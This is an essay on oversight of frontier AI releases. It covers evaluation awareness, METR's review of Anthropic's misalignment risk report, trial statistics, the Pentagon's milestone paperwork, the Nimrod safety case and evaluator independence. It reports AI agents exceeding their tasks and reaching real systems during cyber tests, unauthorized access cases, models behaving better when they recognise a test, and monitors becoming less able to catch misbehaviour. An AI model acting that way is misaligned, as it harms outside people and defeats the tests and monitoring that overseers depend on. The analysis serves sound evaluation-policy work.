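
Realistic tests can themselves cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave agents internet access during a test of their hacking skills because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and systems. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring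 and reconsidered how it designed the tests. By October 1 it could resume most of its evaluation work.

The Army can test a missile on an empty range, but the most realistic place to test a hacking agent is the internet that everyone else uses. Testers should therefore have good evidence that they can contain the agent before they make a test more realistic.

### When a model recognizes the test

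A model may pick up clues that a situation is artificial, such as a password file left in a suspiciously convenient place, and behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and missile testing has no equivalent problem. A model can show it without having a secret plan, because training may have taught it to behave carefully in certain kinds of situation.

Developers' system cards from 2026 report signs of evaluation awareness in frontier models. In March 2026, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that evaluation awareness might weaken the assessment of the model's alignment (METR, 2026). Pistillo and Stix suggest using realistic traps, in which a model has the chance to misbehave and no obvious reason to think anyone is watching. They admit that such traps are hard to build and need constant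 updating as models get better at spotting them.

Testers often look for evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning that a model writes out, but this method may become less dependable. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the paper behind the post, found that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

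A gate can rely more on a failed alignment test than on a passed one, because a model may know it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Cheating is worrying even if the model knew it was in a test, but good behavior may show only how the model acts when it thinks someone is watching.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Many of these problems arose at once in October 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Anthropic had made the argument in August, in a 186-page report on the models it had on July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that it used only internally. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for cybersecurity, noted that the company had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

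Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the argument from eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that they are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior generally and is unknown to the company. Anthropic supports the claim about misalignment with its experience of earlier models, its work with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on ruling out misalignment that the company, by definition, doesn't know about. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

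Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument was coherent and saw some examples that the public version left out, but they didn't examine the models or company records. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing from the company.

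METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' limited abilities made a catastrophe unlikely even if they were misaligned. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing the unpublished examples, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

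Someone can agree with the rating and still criticize the report. Limited ability is a temporary reason for confidence because models' abilities grow within months, and that reason is lost if the decider records only "risk: low". The decider should also record why the risk is low, and reopen the approval when the reason no longer holds. An approval that depends on limited ability shouldn't carry over to a more capable model, even if the new model's alignment tests look just as good.

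On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to get access similar to an employee's. The reviewers of the misalignment argument had begun earlier, on different terms, and didn't have this access. METR used much fuller access for a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

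The public can't check most of the reasoning behind that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other AI developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, though, and a government reviewer with access to the full evidence would be better placed than the public to check the conclusions of both companies and evaluators.

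### How many clean trials are enough

Better access doesn't remove a basic statistical limit on testing. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this expression equals 0.05. At any higher failure rate, the testers would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

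| Independent trials with no failures | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the testers need roughly 474,000 trials to support the same claim. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 might be too high. If agents carried out 10 million tasks a day, they would fail 100 times a day at that rate.

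Anthropic's four cases of unauthorized access show how easily a small sample can miss rare failures. If all four were among the roughly 141,000 transcripts the company searched, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 3 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 10,000 about a 25 percent chance.

The formula also assumes that each trial provides new information, which is seldom true for AI. Testers often run the same scenario many times, or write hundreds of variations on one template. Suppose they run 300 scenarios 1,000 times each. If repeated runs of a scenario always gave the same result, the testers would have only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000. Usually the runs are only partly alike. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

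*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between them. With 1,000 runs per scenario and a correlation of only 0.1, 300,000 trials are worth about 3,000. The testers would learn more from new scenarios than from further repetition.

Trials are also rarely representative of real use. Test tasks tend to be shorter and tidier than real ones, and attackers don't choose their requests at random. Once someone finds a wording that defeats a filter, they can reuse and publish it. A filter that blocks 99,999 out of 100,000 random harmful requests may still fail often in real use if many attackers send the one that gets through.

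Evaluation awareness makes the sample even less representative. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of 300,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30,000 provide evidence about how it acts when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper bound is 1 in 10,000. If it recognizes every test, even a million clean trials give no upper bound for real use. Testers usually don't know what share the model recognized, so they can't simply correct the figure.

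A few hundred trials can thus be enough to reject a model, but no realistic number of trials can by itself show that catastrophic failure is rare enough. Pistillo and Stix warn that absence of evidence isn't strict evidence of absence, so they want controls that would limit the harm from a model that had fooled its testers. A developer has to combine test results with evidence about those controls, and a reviewer has to judge the argument that connects the two.

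### Who should bear the burden of proof

The evidence at a gate will often be inconclusive, so it matters a great deal which side has the burden of proof. Under US law, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. But companies can sell most dietary supplements without approval, and the government must show that a supplement is unsafe in order to take it off the market.

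The case for treating frontier models like drugs rests mainly on information and incentives. The developer knows how it trained the model, controls access to it and earns money from its release. Outsiders can't prove that a model is dangerous if they can't examine it properly, so putting the burden of proof on them would reward a company for withholding access. The public would also bear most of the harm from a disaster, and nobody can recall published weights or undo a serious attack.

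There are also good arguments against requiring very strong evidence. No developer can prove that a catastrophe won't happen, so a gate that required proof would amount to a ban. Delays also harm people, such as patients who would have benefited from a medical discovery. If the rule applies only to careful developers, less careful ones may get ahead. And the people applying it would have no agreed standard of acceptable risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and list when to accept a risk as an open problem. An official with wide discretion and no settled standard could block a company for political reasons.

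Shifting the burden of proof to the government limits that danger but can make the power to stop a model almost useless. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that a draft bill the company shared with Congress seemed to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better but disagreed with the main point of Calvin's criticism.

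Some of the disagreement goes away if the burden of proof depends on what the developer wants to do. A small trial that the company can stop within seconds shouldn't need as much evidence as publishing the weights. Before a step that is hard to reverse, the developer should have to convince a reviewer with no stake in the project that the step is safe enough, and if the safety case is inconclusive, the step should wait. The developer would need a sound argument that the risk is acceptably low, with the doubts stated, because nobody can prove that nothing will go wrong. For reversible steps, the developer could go ahead on weaker evidence if the reviewer could stop the work on reasonable suspicion, without first proving that the model was dangerous. A team that couldn't predict how its agent would behave on the internet could still test it in a sealed sandbox, but it would have to answer that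 question before connecting the agent.

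## How reviews turn into paperwork

A developer that has to prove its case will produce documents, and those documents can accumulate without affecting anyone's decision. Usually nobody intends this. At the Pentagon it happened over about forty years, mostly because people responded reasonably to real problems.

The US Defense Department's first policy on milestone reviews, issued in 1971, was seven pages long. It kept few layers of authority above the program office and relied on one main document for each decision. After programs underestimated their costs, officials began requiring cost estimates. Trouble with logistics, design and immature technology led them to require more plans and assessments. GAO, in *Acquisition Reform* (2015), accepts that all these areas badly needed improvement. But by 2013 a program approaching Milestone B had to meet up to 49 information requirements.

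Each new document also needs specialists to check it, and specialists rarely complain that a plan says too much about their own subject. Pentagon officials told GAO that nobody held these reviewers accountable for the delays and costs their comments caused. The department's head of systems engineering issued guidance to keep plans short, but one Navy program's plan still grew from 100 pages to 243 as it moved up through the levels of review, because staff kept asking for additions.

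Program teams then start writing for the reviewers. They spend a lot of time reconciling comments from offices that disagree, and the easiest wording to agree on is often the vaguest. Getting out of a requirement can be harder than meeting it. An F-22 upgrade program asked for waivers from 17 requirements and got two. The official at the top can't read thousands of pages and so relies on summaries and briefings that have passed through several offices. By then, a serious doubt in an engineer's draft may have become a mild caveat or disappeared.

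### GAO's 2015 study of milestone reviews

Congress ordered GAO to find out which parts of the process added little or no value. GAO surveyed the managers of 24 major programs that had been through Milestone B or C since 2010, along with 40 officials and offices above them, including the acquisition chiefs of the three military departments. Both groups rated the value of each information requirement, and the managers reported how long it took to write the material and get it approved. GAO also collected more timing data from 15 program offices and looked closely at four programs. It didn't choose the programs at random, so the results may not hold for other programs.

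The main findings were:

- Programs took more than two years, on average, to complete the requirements for one milestone. Review and approval took about half of that time.
- Writing the material took an average of 5,600 staff days, or roughly two dozen people working for a year. This leaves out the reviewers' own time, which the programs had no way of tracking.
- Documents could go through eight levels of review, one after another. Up to 56 offices could review an Air Force acquisition strategy, some of them more than once.
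- Nine programs gave an average of 55 briefings each in the year and a half before Milestone B.
- Officials considered only about half of the requirements highly valuable.
- Program managers thought that the reviews added high value to 10 percent of the documents, moderate value to 61 percent and less than that to the remaining 29 percent.

The last figure comes from people whose work was under review, and they had reason to resent the reviews. However, the executives directly above them and the acquisition chiefs gave similar ratings. But one of the three chiefs and some senior Pentagon officials found staff reviews helpful, because these ensured that documents were good enough before an executive saw them.

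A bigger limitation is that GAO asked officials how valuable they found a document rather than how often it had changed a decision. Officials gave one of the lowest ratings to the plan for preventing corrosion. That could mean the plan is useless, or that officials pay little attention to corrosion until it causes problems. GAO's stronger argument was that costs and schedules hadn't improved significantly as oversight grew, although nobody knows how the same programs would have done with less oversight.

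GAO also found much faster gates. Some classified programs had only one executive between the program manager and a board of senior leaders, whose decisions had to be unanimous, and they generally finished the process in two months. Five companies, including Boeing and Honda, took between a few weeks and a few months. They wrote much the same documents as the Pentagon, but senior managers had to approve only the few that made up the business case. At Motorola Solutions, the program's staff spent the week before the decision meeting settling remaining concerns with the main decision-makers one by one, and the meeting itself typically lasted 30 minutes.

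AI developers can't simply copy these companies. GAO thinks the lighter process works partly because a failed product hurts everyone involved, so managers have good reason to report problems early. A frontier AI company also loses money if its product is late or doesn't work. But it may lose much less if the product works well and harms people who aren't its customers, which is the risk an AI gate is supposed to control.

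### What the Pentagon did about it

GAO recommended that the department drop reviews and requirements that added no value and test a streamlined milestone process on several programs. The department agreed, and GAO has closed both recommendations as implemented. The military services adopted an electronic system for commenting on and approving documents within 14 days. The Army found it could eliminate 17 percent of the documentation requirements it had added itself. In November 2015 Congress moved authority over milestone decisions towards the services, and by 2019 GAO found that many programs had shifted.

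The trials went more slowly. By February 2020 each military department had picked one program, and the three trials were still running in September 2022, more than seven years after the report. GAO closed the recommendation because the services had started the trials and kept them going. Its notes on the two recommendations contain no new figure for the time or staff days that a milestone takes, so the status "implemented" is weak evidence that the burden fell.

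GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) suggests that the underlying problem persists. It found in June that programs were passing early milestone reviews on "paperwork and promises" rather than the performance of an actual product. Leading companies, by contrast, reassess the case for a product at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have validated a basic version of the design. Shortening the paperwork would not be enough to bring the department closer to this practice, because if it cut the 49 requirements to 20 and those 20 were still forecasts, it would make the same decisions, only sooner.

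### The Nimrod safety case

Requiring a safety case instead of a checklist should help prevent this kind of drift. But people can treat a safety case as a formality too, and in Britain this contributed to 14 deaths.

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft refueled in the air during a mission to Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew got a fire warning, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The aircraft exploded within minutes, killing everyone on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refueling, run back along the fuselage and leaked into a bay that contained a very hot air pipe. Design changes made decades earlier had created this risk.

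The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had done most of the work on the actual safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team had managed and finished it. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the job as writing down what they already knew.

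Britain's military air safety regulator uses the case as a warning in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. These were some of the errors:

| Claim in the safety case | Actual condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system in the bay would detect and put out a fire | The bay had no such system |
| The pipe was in use only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
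| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in some places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006 |

At the claimed rate, a fleet that flew 10,000 hours a year would have had one leak a century. BAE's staff also overlooked a valve just in front of the bay that could release fuel during refueling, even though it had done so before.

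People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors, but none of those at the aircraft's home base had helped with the safety case, and few knew it existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. The false claim about the fire system may have done the most harm because, as the Military Aviation Authority points out, it could discourage people from thinking harder about the fire risk.

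The checks on the safety case also failed. *The Nimrod Review* found that BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, and the hot pipe was in both groups. At the 2004 handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately didn't disclose how much remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team didn't read them carefully, and later rated the pipe hazard "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave recalled in his 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

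QinetiQ's signature was probably worse than none, because it let the ministry believe that somebody independent had checked the work.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologized. The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009). He wanted to keep safety cases but shorten them, bring the work in-house and give operators and mechanics a major part in it. He also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety.

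AI developers already write their own safety documents, so outsourcing is less of a worry for them. A new model has no 30-year record to make people complacent, but a company that has released a dozen models without a disaster may easily assume the next one is safe, even if it is far more capable.

A developer could also repeat the error about the fire system. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wasn't monitoring some runs. If it had written a safety case that relied on monitoring for one of them, the document would have described a protection that didn't exist. A reviewer could discover this by triggering a harmless alarm in the run and seeing whether anyone responds, but not by reading the document more closely.

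### Four tests of a working gate

Outsiders can't inspect every file, but four kinds of record would help them tell a working gate from paperwork.

One sign of whether a gate works is how often it delays, changes or stops a project. Suppose that one project in ten has a fault serious enough to justify a delay. The chance that ten projects in a row have no such fault is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so ten straight passes are weak evidence against a gate. For 30 straight passes the chance is about 4 percent, which gives an outsider some reason to doubt the gate. Faults that teams fix before a review should count as changes too. Edits to the documents shouldn't, because then the 143 pages added to the Navy plan would count as evidence that oversight worked.

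OpenAI does fairly well on this test for 2026 because it paused training in August and shelved a model in September. Anthropic also paused training. But these are the dramatic cases, and several followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies. OpenAI's accounts of its gates don't seem to include how many reviews it held or how many ended in an unconditional pass. A company could publish those totals in one line without revealing anything useful to a rival.

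It also matters whether somebody fixed the criteria before seeing the results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes automated tests with preset performance levels that indicate a model may have reached a new level of danger. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how good the tests were. Some room for judgment makes sense, because a flawed test shouldn't settle the matter. OpenAI has also used its judgment cautiously, treating models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. But the same freedom would let a company explain away a bad score. To guard against that, it could report every case where its judgment differed from what the preset level indicated, and in which direction.

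OpenAI has no such levels yet for harmful manipulation, which includes using a model to run influence campaigns. Its approach to this risk is still "exploratory", and the company thinks monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but it leaves the release gate with no fixed criterion on manipulation that a model could fail.

A third useful record is the list of open items, with an owner, a deadline and the evidence that closed each one. The Nimrod team had a list of hazards but approved the safety case with 40 percent of them open. An item should be closed only when somebody shows that the fix works, or when the decider accepts the risk in writing and explains why. Changing the item's label, as the ministry's team did with the hot pipe, is not enough.

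AI developers disclose many unresolved issues, but it is harder to find out what happens to them. A system card describes a model around the time of its release, so readers may have to compare one card with the next to learn whether the developer solved a problem. For example, METR raised the problem of evaluation awareness in March 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as a limitation in August, by which time more capable models had arrived. Anthropic was open about the problem, which is hard to solve. At OpenAI, a training team could respond to a dissent report by fixing the problem or by writing a paragraph of disagreement, so the record should show which it did.

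The last test is to check, after a failure, whether anyone had flagged the danger at the gate. If nobody had, the evidence was poor, and if somebody had, the decision was bad or nobody followed up. On the Nimrod, BAE had listed the hot pipe as a hazard, but nobody assessed it properly. The test also needs a count of false alarms, because a team that lists 500 hazards for every model can later claim to have warned of almost anything.

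The AI gates did badly here in the summer of 2026. OpenAI took about two months to recognize what its models' unauthorized traffic meant. Anthropic found its own cases only by searching old transcripts, so its earlier checks had presumably missed them. The public doesn't know whether any reviewer at either company had warned that a model might break into a real organization's systems during a test. Companies would answer that question by publishing the relevant part of the earlier review after each serious incident.

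### The case for keeping the documents

A document can be worth writing even if it never stops a project. Haddon-Cave could establish who had done what partly because the safety case and its reports still existed. He criticized eight people by role across the three organizations. Without those documents, each organization could have blamed the other two. A manager who has to sign a statement that a risk is acceptable may also examine the risk more carefully, knowing that an investigator could read the statement later.

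Writing things down also exposes gaps, because when a team has to name the protection against each hazard, a missing one is hard to overlook. The Nimrod reports had many such gaps, and a careful reader would have seen them. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable", because they give people a structure for thinking about risks.

This is also the reasoning behind California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, explains that lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and exposing the public to serious harm if they wait. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later, and it lets officials check what companies claim about their own safety. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. On this view, calling the documents a failed gate would be unfair, since California didn't set them up as one.

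These are good reasons to keep records, but they don't justify every record. The unread Nimrod safety case gave people false confidence, and an average program's documents took 5,600 staff days that could have gone to engineering or testing. A document also can't expose a gap or assign responsibility if its authors know nobody will read it.

California still has to decide how detailed developers' frameworks should be. GAO advised the Pentagon to ask whether the reason for each requirement still applied. California could do this from the start by naming, for each item it requires, the official who will use it and the decision it should inform. If it can't name either, it should probably leave the item out. It could also review the list every year or two, since a requirement that made sense for one generation of models may be useless for the next.

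## How reviewers come to side with the program

Naming the official who will use a document doesn't help much if that official already wants the project to go ahead. Reviewer capture is the process by which those who judge a program come to serve its interests. It seldom involves a bribe. A captured reviewer may be honest and hard-working, and may sincerely believe that the project deserves to pass. Capture can happen by several routes:

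- The reviewer depends on the program for information and has no other account to compare it with.
- Reviewers and program staff share a career path, so a reviewer may hope to work for the company next year.
- The program or its supporters control the reviewer's budget or access.
- Reviewers and program staff share an outlook because they trained together and believe in the product.
- People who object suffer for it, and their colleagues notice.

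The economist George Stigler explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) why regulators might serve an industry. A few companies each have a lot at stake in a rule, while the public's losses are spread so thinly that nobody has much reason to organize. For example, a contractor will fight hard for a $1 billion production order that costs each of about 150 million US taxpayers less than $7.

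In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn that people often allege capture without proving it. To prove it, an investigator has to explain what the public interest required, and show that decisions moved away from that interest towards the industry's and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. An official who approves a weak program may have had bad information rather than been captured.

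Few allegations about weapons programs or AI companies would meet that standard, but the people who design a gate don't need to wait for proof. Federal law bars US judges from hearing a case if they own shares in one of the parties, whether or not the shares would have affected the verdict.

### Optimistic estimates

The sponsors of a weapons program have to compete for money before anyone knows what it will cost, and they know the most about the program. A low estimate helps them win funding. By the time the estimate proves wrong, the program has contracts, a workforce and supporters in Congress.

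The Pentagon tries to address this by having analysts outside the program prepare a second cost estimate, but officials can ignore it. In 2003, the program office estimated that a planned weather satellite system would cost $7.2 billion, while the Air Force's cost analysis agency estimated $8.8 billion. Officials used the lower figure. The cost later exceeded both estimates, and the White House ended the joint program in 2010.

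Congress strengthened independent cost estimating in 2009 by creating an office whose director needs Senate confirmation. The year before, GAO had found that the Pentagon's independent estimates tended to be closer to the real cost than the services' own, but still too low. One reason they were low is that independent analysts work largely from the program office's technical description of the weapon. If the office understates a satellite's weight, both estimates will probably be too low, even though the analysts' separate budget protects them from pressure.

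### From the Pentagon to its contractors

GAO reported in 2021 that 14 of the largest defense contractors had employed 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials in 2019 who had left the Pentagon within about the previous five years. The count shows how common the move is, but not whether any of them had favored a future employer while at the Pentagon.

Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force acquisition official, negotiated with Boeing over a plan to lease tanker aircraft while also discussing a job there. She pleaded guilty in 2004, admitted that she had agreed to a higher price than she thought appropriate, and went to prison for nine months. Prosecutors had evidence of the job talks, but such evidence is rare because an official who only hopes for an offer leaves no record of it.

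Under federal law, officials who played certain roles in a contract worth more than $10 million must wait a year before taking pay from that contractor. The wait weakens the link between a decision and a later job with the contractor, but a patient official can still hope for one. A much longer ban would keep some experts out of government, and reviewers with no industry experience would depend even more on what contractors told them.

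### The cut to the test office

GAO examined 13 weapons programs in 1997 and found that the Pentagon's test office, which reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense, had generally made operational tests more realistic and thorough. But the Secretary still had a great deal of control over the office's staffing.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He wrote in his memorandum that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that the law didn't require and that hindered fielding weapons quickly. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

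Some work in any office is redundant, and the past record of Pentagon reviews makes the complaint about delay believable. But when GAO asked the services in 2015 about significant disputes with the test office, they named about 40 of roughly 450 programs, so most programs had apparently avoided a serious dispute.

The office had been overseeing more than 200 programs, so it now had at least four for every member of staff, counting support staff. With fewer people to question test plans and watch trials, it may depend more on the services and their programs for information, even though its legal independence hasn't changed. It will take years to learn whether faults got through as a result, because troops may not discover them until they use the weapons. The cut alone doesn't show that Hegseth meant to weaken a critic, since a sincere attempt to save money would look much the same.

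### Optimism and dissent inside the Pentagon

In April 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy, was broadly on track. Within weeks the contractors admitted that they would miss the schedule and exceed the contract's price ceiling, and Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991. A Navy inquiry found that cost analysts had foreseen large overruns but managers had preferred more hopeful figures. It blamed a culture in which people felt pressure not to pass bad news upwards. Nobody had to order a cover-up, because everyone involved wanted the Navy to have the aircraft.

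Reviewers who resist that mood can put their careers at risk. In the 1980s James Burton, an Air Force colonel working on weapons tests at the Pentagon, pressed the Army to fire at Bradley armored vehicles loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in combat. The Air Force ordered him to move to Alaska, then dropped the order after Congress took an interest. Burton later retired rather than accept another transfer. In *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), he describes the moves as retaliation, though that is one side's account. Congress later required realistic live-fire tests by law, so reviewers who asked for such a test could cite a legal duty, which is much safer than relying on personal courage.

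### What AI evaluators may see

AI companies control nearly all the information about their unreleased models. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's Sam Altman responded the same day by pledging ongoing, "employee-like" access.

OpenAI's first program, announced in November, is narrower. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' inner workings). Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning and selected alignment tests. OpenAI approves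 the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. It will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, can explain whether redactions affected its conclusions, and will give the complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. These protections make it harder for OpenAI to hide that it withheld something, though it could still keep an important fact from the public.

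Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

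NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes further limits. If an employee who isn't on a list of approved contacts approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

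Some limits are reasonable, because someone could steal a model's secrets from an evaluator's laptop. But the list of approved contacts seems like a poor choice of security measure. It limits who can speak to evaluators without OpenAI knowing, and an engineer with an awkward concern may not want the company to know about the conversation.

Evaluators that depend on a company for access have still published criticism of it. METR tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents this year and reported several gaps. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that an Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion. However, this dependence lets the company choose what the reviewer looks at.

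### A small field

Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have moved between AI companies, government institutes and outside evaluators. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the fall had typical careers. Tomek Korbak came from Anthropic. Jasmine Wang had interned at OpenAI, then led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before returning. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, which now assesses OpenAI.

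Policy researchers also move to companies and government. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the report on California's law that Ziosi co-wrote, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. These moves aren't evidence of favoritism. They are hard to avoid in such a small field, and a government that refused to hire anyone from the companies might not understand what the companies told it.

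Evaluators still have an incentive to avoid upsetting labs. An evaluator at a nonprofit may earn far less than a lab would pay, and a reputation for causing trouble could make a later job offer less likely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its rules for assessors, which is more than most informal arrangements have had. An outside body should also be able to enforce such rules, because otherwise OpenAI would have to police conflicts of interest created by evaluators wanting to work there.

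People can also still have obligations to a company after they leave it. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff from ever criticizing the company. Those who refused to sign could lose vested shares probably worth millions of dollars, according to Piper's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story came out. A former employee who had signed could have become a government tester and been unable to speak freely about the company's models.

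Shared careers also produce a shared outlook, which could make reviewers either lenient or strict. Evaluators and safety staff tend to believe that AI could be extremely dangerous, which may make them quicker to see a threat. But they may also come to think that their favorite lab must stay ahead of worse ones, which would make delaying that lab seem dangerous too. OpenAI describes outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation", but that protection is weaker if the outsiders learned the same methods from the same people.

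OpenAI's decision to split up its Preparedness team raises a similar issue inside the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives one argument for the split, that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. But specialists who sit with the engineers and work to the same deadline may also start to want the product shipped, so somebody outside the team still has to review the result.

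### Who pays the evaluator

Suppose a company pays an evaluator $10 million a year, and a harsh report would reduce the chance of renewal from 90 to 60 percent. The report would cost the evaluator an expected $3 million. The prospect of losing that money can affect how the evaluator's managers word a finding even if nobody threatens them, and they may not admit this to themselves.

Anthropic has set out a good rule that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on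 embedded evaluation*, 2026).

Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and would survive losing Anthropic as a client. But the relevant specialists work for one AI unit, Faculty, which may depend on the contract much more than its parent company. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI, and in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. A serious finding against Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

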